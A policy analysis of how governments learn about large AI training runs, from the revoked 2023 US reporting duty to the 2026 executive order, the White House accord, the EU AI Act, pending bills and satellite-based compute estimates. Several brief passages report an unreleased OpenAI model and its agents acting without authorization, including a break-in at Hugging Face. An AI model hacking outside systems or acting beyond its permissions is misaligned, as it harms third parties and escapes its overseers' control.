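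Even prompt and honest answers would not have given BIS any power over the run. According to Steptoe, the rule would have let the bureau collect information but not require any particular safety measure. In the example, the lab could have begun training on June 1 without BIS's approval, even if its answers the day before had been alarming. A late or incomplete answer would not have delayed the start either. Officials could have warned other parts of the government, which would have needed their own legal powers to intervene.

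The public would have learned nothing from the filings, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose this kind of information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. This confidentiality protects trade secrets, and companies would probably have fought the reporting requirement harder without it. It would also have left a company in Hugging Face's position, with no connection to the developer, without warning that a model able to break into its servers was in training.

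## What was lost when the order was revoked in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. By then BIS had carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent reporting rule, but had not put the rule into force. How much was lost depends on what companies had already told the government, what they would have had to tell it later, and how many training runs were large enough to require reporting.

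### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in Executive Order 14148. The AI order is 59th on the list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on West Bank sanctions. In the opening section, Trump objects to diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gives no reason specific to AI. He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

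Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs three presidential advisers to review every action, including policies and regulations, that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order. Agencies must suspend, revise or rescind any action that might stand in the way of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allows. Until they have done so, they must grant companies every available exemption. The order does not mention the reporting duty or require the advisers to publish their findings.

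The September 2024 proposal needed no repeal, because a proposed rule isn't binding until the agency finalizes it. AGORA listed it as unfinished, based on a November 2024 copy of the text. BIS does not appear to have finalized it or announced its withdrawal since, so its formal status is unclear. In practice, it could hardly have gone ahead unchanged, because BIS had cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority and had taken from the order most of the subjects that companies would have to report on.

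BIS was much more open about ending the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of export controls that the Biden administration had issued on January 15, 2025. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called burdensome and harmful to American innovation. Unlike the reporting proposal, the Diffusion Rule was about to require companies to comply, so BIS had to tell them whether it still applied.

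### What Commerce had collected

The Biden administration began using the reporting power in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the Hoover Institution on January 26 that the government was preparing to make technology companies report on models trained with a large amount of computing power. BIS issued its survey the same day. The White House then announced in a fact sheet, quoted in Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), that the administration had invoked the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports, especially of safety test results.

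By September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The most specific official account came that autumn in the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), which says companies had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned that could do such training.

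That statement omits the companies' names and the number of reports. It also leaves out whether any plan involved a run above 10^26 operations, whether any test result worried officials, and whether anyone checked the answers. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules would explain why Commerce withheld the contents, though an official count of reports probably wouldn't have exposed anyone's secrets.

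BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, an oddly vague range for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. The zero could mean that no company had yet reported a qualifying run or cluster, or BIS may have chosen a range wide enough to conceal the actual number.

BIS also seems to have conducted the survey only once. It planned to learn of later changes through the quarterly reports in the proposed rule, which suggests that it had no regular schedule for updates before then. Commerce presumably still has any answers from early 2024, but they predate the cluster used for Grok 3.

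### Whether Grok 3 crossed the threshold in time

Grok 3 may have reached the reporting threshold while Biden's order was in force. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it is the first model estimated to have passed 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, about four weeks after the revocation, but the order applied to training, and most of Grok 3's training took place earlier. BIS said in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which did not cover models still in training.

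xAI brought Colossus, its cluster in Tennessee, online over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it contained 100,000 H100s. In early January 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 3 had finished pre-training with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* infers from the timing that xAI used Colossus.

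Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, so Musk's multiple implies about 3 × 10^26 for Grok 3's pre-training. At 34 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would need 103 days to do that much work, which fits within the roughly 123 days between the cluster's launch and Musk's announcement. Epoch AI's higher estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 would have required about 44 percent utilization if xAI had done all the work on those chips in those 123 days. That is possible, but the total may include later training or work on additional chips.

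The conclusion is the same whichever estimate is right. The table shows how late xAI could have started training on 100,000 H100s and still passed 10^26 operations before January 20, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

| Utilization | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117 | September 25, 2024 |
| 20% | 59 | November 22, 2024 |
| 34% | 34 | December 16, 2024 |
| 45% | 26 | December 25, 2024 |

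If xAI started the run in early September and reached 34 percent utilization, the run passed the threshold of 10^26 operations in early October. So at least one run almost certainly crossed the threshold while the order was in force. Some doubt remains because the evidence comes mainly from Musk and xAI, and no outsider has published usage records.

It is less certain whether xAI had to report the run. The order told Commerce to require reports, and Commerce did so by surveying companies it had identified. xAI was about six months old when BIS sent the survey. Musk said Colossus took 122 days to build, which would mean work began in about May 2024, more than three months after the survey. Even if xAI received the survey and answered it fully, it could at most have described a plan. The proposed rule would have required a notice, but BIS published the rule nine days after the Labor Day weekend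 and never finalized it.

Colossus was also close to the cluster threshold. Its 100,000 chips fell about 1 percent short when measured with 16-bit numbers, but were well over it with 8-bit numbers. xAI could therefore have argued that it didn't have to report the cluster until it added another 1,200 chips.

### The case for revoking it

In the second order, Trump gave as his reason that existing AI policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation". He also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias". Biden's order covered much more than reporting, and these complaints may fit other parts of it better. The reporting duty didn't delay any training run or require changes to any model, and even the permanent version would have cost little compared with a frontier run.

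The legal objection that Republicans had been making since 2023 is a better argument. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte argued to Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing military supplies in wartime. Raimondo answered by citing other uses of the act, such as semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which shares his view. If a company had refused to answer and won in court, the government might have lost the survey power for AI altogether. On this view, Congress should decide whether developers have a permanent duty to report their safety tests to the government, and revoking the order left it free to do so.

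The reporting duty was also likely to apply to more companies over time. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. BIS expected its survey to reach no more than 15 large companies, but it could have come to cover many smaller ones. Biden's order told Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, though, so this growth would have been a reason to raise the threshold rather than abolish the duty.

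Trump could have revoked the rest of Biden's order and kept the survey, which served some of his own aims, since his administration wanted AI dominance for the sake of national security. BIS wanted the answers partly to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, which Wilson Sonsini's lawyers took as a hint of public funding. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) suggests that officials could also have used the results to identify models secure enough for national defense.

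### What developers no longer had to tell the government

Advance notice was probably the most valuable thing the government gave up. The proposed rule would have required companies to declare large runs planned for the next six months. SSI announced its Nvidia deal on July 27, 2026. If the new systems had led SSI to plan a run above 10^26 operations before April 15, 2027, it would have had to tell BIS by October 15, 2026. Developers that sell products usually reveal a large model when they launch it, but SSI may not launch anything for years.

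**Cluster locations** are a smaller loss, because a cluster on the scale of Colossus needs a large building and a lot of electricity, and its owner often wants publicity. Fortune could report the state, the number of chips and the chip type within days. But press coverage is uneven, and Biden's order would have required a company to report a site even if it wanted to keep it secret. The cluster report would not have revealed who was renting the machines.

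Information about security is harder to replace. The order required developers to describe how they protected their training runs and model weights from theft, and they have good reasons not to publish that. The government can still ask for these details when it buys a model, and a contractor that wants the sale will usually cooperate, but the government has no such leverage over a company with nothing for sale.

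The government also had test results from the US AI Safety Institute, a part of Commerce. By the time of the anniversary statement, the institute had signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers and tested one new model before its release. Its tests were probably more informative than a company's summary, because officials could choose what to test. But it ran them ahead of a launch, under agreements that other developers had not signed. The order covered results from models that nobody planned to release, as long as the developer had run the tests.

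The government kept some legal basis for asking questions. BIS's survey power came from the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can repeal. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated that power to Commerce, and it was not among the 78 orders that Trump revoked. BIS could therefore still have sent AI companies another industrial survey in January 2025, although opponents would have raised the same legal objection.

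The revocation removed the president's instruction to ask companies for information and the definitions of which models and clusters counted. A survey reaches only companies that officials have already identified, whereas the proposed rule would have required companies to come forward themselves. This difference matters most for a new developer that few people in Washington have heard of.

### How much the loss mattered

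One good reason to think little was lost is that only one qualifying run is known from the 15 months the order lasted. The permanent rule never took effect, but this matters little because companies answered the survey without it. Nobody is known to have checked the reports, but officials still learn from an unchecked report that a run exists, and lying in it carries a legal risk. IAPS had suggested a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties, which would have given BIS something to compare the reports with.

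In January 2025, it was somewhat premature to say, as the opposing view does, that the United States was giving up its only federal duty triggered by training itself just as large runs were becoming common. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took only about 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, about a seventh as many as Grok 3, which was released the same month. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, citing Epoch AI's work, that OpenAI then used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

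By September 2025, Grok 3 was no longer the only model thought to have crossed 10^26. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) refers to "some recent models" and lists Grok 4 as the largest. Epoch AI projects about 10 such models by the start of 2027 if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. Even the low figure is ten times the number known when Trump revoked the order.

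The loss looks small judged by what Commerce had on file in January 2025, but considerably larger judged by the reports it would have received over the next two years. The larger loss depends on the rule being finished and surviving. The Biden administration did not finish it in the roughly 14 weeks between the end of the comment period and the change of president. A later administration might have weakened the rule, or a court might have struck it down.

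Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period will generally be publicly known, which is reasonable for companies that compete for customers. But for a company like SSI, a report to BIS might have been the only notice the government got of a large model.

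## What governments can learn about a large training run now

No federal rule has replaced the reporting duty that Trump revoked. In 2026 his administration made two voluntary arrangements with AI developers instead. The European Union, meanwhile, gained the power to enforce a notification duty that begins at a tenth of the old American threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators, and Congress has several bills in front of it. How much any of these measures would tell a government about a model that its developer keeps to itself depends on:

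- what triggers the measure;
- whether it is binding;
- whether it reaches a model that is never released;
- what the government receives.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, after new models had made finding and exploiting software flaws much faster. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for determining which models are "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the final decision. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the benchmarks measure advanced cyber capabilities. Neither account mentions a compute threshold, so a run of 10^27 operations would not by itself bring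 a model under the order.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers by August 1, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
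- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model before its general launch.

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order prohibits using this part of it to require a license or permit for developing or releasing a model. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, which could leave agencies room to offer incentives. The administration also has less formal ways to apply pressure. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But officials can apply such pressure only if they know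 the model exists.

A company that plans no release, such as SSI, has little reason to volunteer. The 30-day access period counts back from a release to trusted partners, so it never begins without a release date. Most of the benefits also go to companies with something to sell, and SSI has no launch to prepare or contracts to win. The government can help a developer choose its first users before a launch, and Arnold & Porter expect that standards developed under the framework may later become conditions for government contracts.

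SSI would, however, be exposing research that it guards unusually closely. The order makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Those terms lower the risk of a leak but give SSI nothing in return for taking that risk.

A secretive lab might still come forward to get the NSA's opinion on a model that is still under development, since the NSA probably knows things about hacking that the lab's own testers don't. But the lab would have to be worried already about what its model could do, and it would have to trust an intelligence agency with the answer.

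The order leaves a lot to the developer, as the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in shows. The benchmarks are meant to measure the kind of hacking ability it had. But OpenAI never meant to release the model, so the access period would not have applied even if the framework had been ready in July. The government would have seen the model only if OpenAI had decided to ask about it.

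### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

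1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developers' intentions;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers models that the signatories never release. That makes it broader than the June order. It might also have helped at OpenAI in the summer, when one team noticed some of the agents' unauthorized behavior weeks before the company's leaders understood its significance. A team assigned to follow up such findings, and a board committee expecting reports on them, could have shortened the delay.

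Under the accord's reported terms, the auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody has to tell the government that a training run exists or what the auditor found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The accord also creates no legal obligations. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

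Nvidia has signed the accord, but SSI has not. The commitments concern a company's own frontier models, and the published accounts mention no duty to check on the developers it supplies, so Nvidia's signature doesn't bring SSI's models under the accord.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in a September 12 essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman was among those who agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that the essay also proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for the rest of the industry, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

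An evaluator who works inside a developer could learn far more than a compute provider can. Depending on the access the developer grants, the evaluator might use an unreleased model, read its test results and ask the staff how they are using it. The evaluator would not have to wait for the model to cross a compute threshold or be released.

Both pledges are voluntary and cover only the two companies that made them. Neither, as reported, includes a promise to inform a government. An evaluator who found something alarming would probably first have to check whether their contract allowed them to tell the US government. The developer also decides which evaluators get access and, unless it gives up the right, when that access ends. The pledges could therefore make the two companies safer without officials learning anything new.

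### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act contains the rule now in force that is closest to the old American duty. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

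Those last words can move the deadline to before training starts. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, a large run takes so much planning, including setting aside compute in advance, that a developer can know the run will pass the threshold before training finishes.

The lab in the earlier example plans to train on 45,000 H100s from June 1. At 34 percent utilization, its run would pass 10^25 operations in less than eight days. If the lab settled the plan on April 1 and meant to sell the model in the EU, its EU notice would be due by April 15, nearly seven weeks before training begins. By coincidence, its first notice under the rule BIS proposed would have been due the same day. The EU duty would also cover much smaller projects, since about 3,800 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days.

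The notice may be short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most models means an estimate of training compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is within 30 percent of the true figure. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission.

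The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the training compute, training time and energy used, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand further information and evaluate a model itself. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, whereas the 2023 US order would have kept nearly everything confidential.

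The duty is binding, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with no sales, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is small compared with the $430 million cost of the 90-day run in earlier examples.

### A developer that sells nothing in Europe

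All of this applies only to a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. The Act covers a model only if that market is the EU's. The company's location doesn't matter, and the chips' location doesn't seem to either, so a lab could train a model in a Finnish data center, sell nothing in the EU and not have to notify the Commission.

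The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. This appears to conflict with a duty to give notice during training, because a model in training is still in development. The two provisions are consistent if the duty depends on the developer's plans. On that reading, a company has to notify the Commission early if it intends to sell its model in the EU, but not if it intends to keep the model to itself. Any other reading would give the words "becomes known" almost no effect.

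The Commission's guidelines define placing a model on the market more broadly than ordinary sales. Their examples include offering a download, a chatbot or paid access through other companies' software. They also include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This follows another recital, which exempts only "purely internal" uses without those effects.

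That wording could matter for a company that sells some models in Europe and leaves others unreleased. If an unreleased model is used only in experiments, it probably stays outside the Act. If it screens the company's European job applicants, it affects people's rights and is probably covered. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a product on sale in the EU is harder to classify. The Commission could call that use essential, while the company could answer that its engineers would manage without the model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

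SSI sells nothing, so it has no product that an internal model could be essential to. Unless its models affect people in the EU in some other way, it does not have to notify the Commission, however large its training runs are. If SSI finished a model and only then decided to sell it in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission, but the Commission would learn of the run around the time of the launch.

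### State laws

Training compute alone can bring a developer under California's SB 53 long before it releases a model. According to the definitions published by Counsel Stack, the law covers anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. But it does not require developers to tell the state about a training run. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must send regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. SSI would therefore have to report to California only after a critical safety incident. Two related laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, do not appear to require notice of a training run either.

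### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point the BIS proposal left open. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending, including those of its affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

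| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties that reach unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; send risk summaries on internal use, normally every three months; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo an assessment by a licensed outside organization at least every six months |

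A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a lab that has billions to spend but sells nothing would stay in the lowest one. However, the bill does not define revenue, and a rich startup may earn substantial interest. At 4 percent a year, about $420 million in the bank would earn $50 million over three years, and SSI has raised at least $3 billion. If interest counted as revenue, SSI could well be a large developer.

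Even then, the government would not get the report it lost in 2025. Registration requires the developer's name, offices, main owners and contact details, but not the size, date or location of its training runs. The quarterly summaries cover the risks of using models internally, so they would usually come after at least some training. They could still reveal a model the public had never heard of, which none of the voluntary arrangements guarantees.

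The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Biden's order gave the Secretary no such power. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The power extends to the lowest tier, so Commerce could halt a run at a lab like SSI, but the bill gives it no routine way to learn that the run is taking place.

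The bill would let the new Commerce official in charge raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, the bill will miss more and more models that would have counted as dangerous when Congress wrote it.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework it is based on covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test matters for SSI because Nvidia's reported $5 billion could raise SSI's spending above the threshold even if it has no sales. Evaluators registered with Commerce would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

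Critics consider Anthropic's draft bill too weak in other ways. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but finds its rulemaking and emergency powers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. He adds that caution about those powers could make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. He prefers the draft's terms for auditors, who would work on an ongoing basis and have better access to information.

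Several other bills would give the government information of a different kind:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days. Commerce would choose the models by capability, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
- A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, including for loss of control. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes some of the tests as classified.
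- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A pause on development would need training-run reports more than the other policies would, because officials can't enforce a pause without knowing who is training what.

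According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A developer can do that entirely with models it never releases, so officials might learn more about unreleased models from these requirements than from the rest of the bill.

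Three days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Any bill not passed by early January expires with the current Congress and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

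Of the measures below, only the revoked duty required advance notice of a training run that might never lead to a product.

| Measure | Trigger | Binding? | Reaches a model that is never released? | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US reporting duty (revoked January 2025) | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Training plans, security measures, who holds the weights, red-team results |
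| US executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities, as judged by the NSA | No | Only if the developer volunteers it | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Training or deploying a frontier model | No | Yes, at the six signatories | Nothing required |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | The companies' own promises | No | Probably, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing required |
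| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, reached or expected | Yes | Usually not | Notice within two weeks; documentation on request |
| California's SB 53 | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Incident reports; risk summaries from developers with high revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Would be, if passed | Yes | Incident reports; registration and risk summaries from large developers |

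## Self-owned data centers and offshore compute

A developer's report on a training run can be verified only if someone else has records that can confirm it. Cloud providers have such records for customers who rent from them, but about half of the computing power that the leading American developers use belongs to them or their parent companies. Developers that rent can also choose a provider in another country, where the government that wants the records may have no power to get them.

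### When the developer is its own host

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, built its two Colossus clusters to train its own Grok models. Until the sale, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer site, Colossus 2, could supply about 946 megawatts to its computing equipment. The estimate was the same in November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic.

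At New Carlisle, Amazon and Anthropic each have a record of the chips Amazon provides. At Colossus 2, SpaceX itself assigns the chips, collects the hardware readings and trains Grok. Its records are probably more detailed than a cloud provider's, but no independent host has a copy. If SpaceX told a government that it had not trained any model with more than 10^26 operations, officials would have no invoice to check that statement against.

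A rule for cloud providers would cover the chips Google rents to Anthropic but not those it assigns to its own lab, Google DeepMind. Meta has no cloud division, so the rule might not apply to it at all. However, Meta rents some chips from Google and CoreWeave, which would have records of the work done on them.

Investors and lenders also know something about these data centers. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. Other companies borrow against their data centers. A lender presumably wants to know how many chips it is lending against but doesn't need to know what they compute.

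A developer that owns data centers can also rent capacity to another developer, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. SpaceX's IPO filing, quoted in Willison (2026), places the training of Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and Anthropic's rented capacity at both Colossus sites. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of the older site at more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX therefore has records of Anthropic's computing at these sites, but Anthropic has no records of SpaceX's. A rule for cloud providers would cover only the capacity that SpaceX rents out at each site.

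That filing is unusually good evidence because it names a model and the place where it is being trained, and the company could be sued if the filing is wrong. SSI is private and doesn't have to publish anything similar.

### How much of the leading developers' compute is self-owned

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It counts research, training and inference together, and gives each total as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

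| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX |

DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 52 percent of the total. The self-owned share is somewhat lower because Meta rents some of its chips. If Meta rented a quarter of them, for example, the figure would be 48 percent.

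The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that it is hard to separate frontier AI from the rest of each company's business, such as choosing which advertisements to show. The self-owned share would be 36 percent if every figure in the table were at the end of its 90 percent range that most favors renting, and 70 percent if every figure were at the opposite end. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the data don't support anything more precise.

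The share could rise. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. SSI could become an owner too. The $5 billion that Nvidia has reportedly committed would pay for a data center of about 130 megawatts at Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

### What permits, power and satellite images reveal

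A large data center is hard to hide, even if the owner publishes nothing about it.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Roughly how many chips a company has bought | Many chips go first to firms that assemble servers; estimates leave out smuggled chips |
| Power contracts and equipment | The size of the grid connection or the on-site power plant | A site need not use all the power available to it |
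| Building and air-quality permits | The owner, the number of buildings, the number and size of backup generators | Plans change, and many local governments publish nothing online |
| Satellite images | When construction started and finished; the number of cooling units | Some buildings have no visible cooling equipment |
| Heat, seen by drones with thermal cameras | Whether the site is operating | A hot building could be running any kind of task |

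Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. It can't count ordinary sales of finished chips because Google designs the TPUs itself.

Epoch AI combines these sources in a public database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. They look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse.
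2. They count the cooling units and fans in a high-resolution image.
3. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat that equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so this gives the power available to the computing equipment.
4. They divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the company was buying at the time.

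At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. They used a model to estimate the cooling capacity from these details, and the result, 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly matched a permit document. The method failed at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

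Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's power capacity at 946 megawatts. It thinks that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for this site means between 680 and 1,320 megawatts. If Nvidia's GB200 systems filled the site, 946 megawatts would support about 450,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of 1.15 million H100s. At 34 percent utilization and with 8-bit numbers, they would perform 10^26 operations in 36 hours, or between 26 and 50 hours allowing for the error in the power estimate. That range is narrow enough to establish that SpaceX could train a model far above the old American threshold of 10^26 operations.

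Mistaking the type of chip can matter more. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, has about 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's power. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Assuming the building contained GB200s would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of about 2.5. Even when the chip type is right, estimates change as evidence comes in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate of Horinger's power was cut in November from 184 megawatts to 170.

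The larger problem is sites missing from Epoch AI's database. By early December 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It concentrates on sites that will eventually exceed about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. But 100 megawatts of GB200s could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks, so a developer could train a very large model at a site too small for the database. Intelligence agencies probably know of more sites than Epoch AI does. Private customers of SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose satellite-based model is not public, may also know of more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

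None of these sources can show what a data center is training. The researchers often don't know which company is using a site, because rental deals are secret and a single site may serve many customers. A fast power meter might detect a training run's repeating pattern of power use, as earlier simulations suggested, but the site's owner would have to let someone install it.

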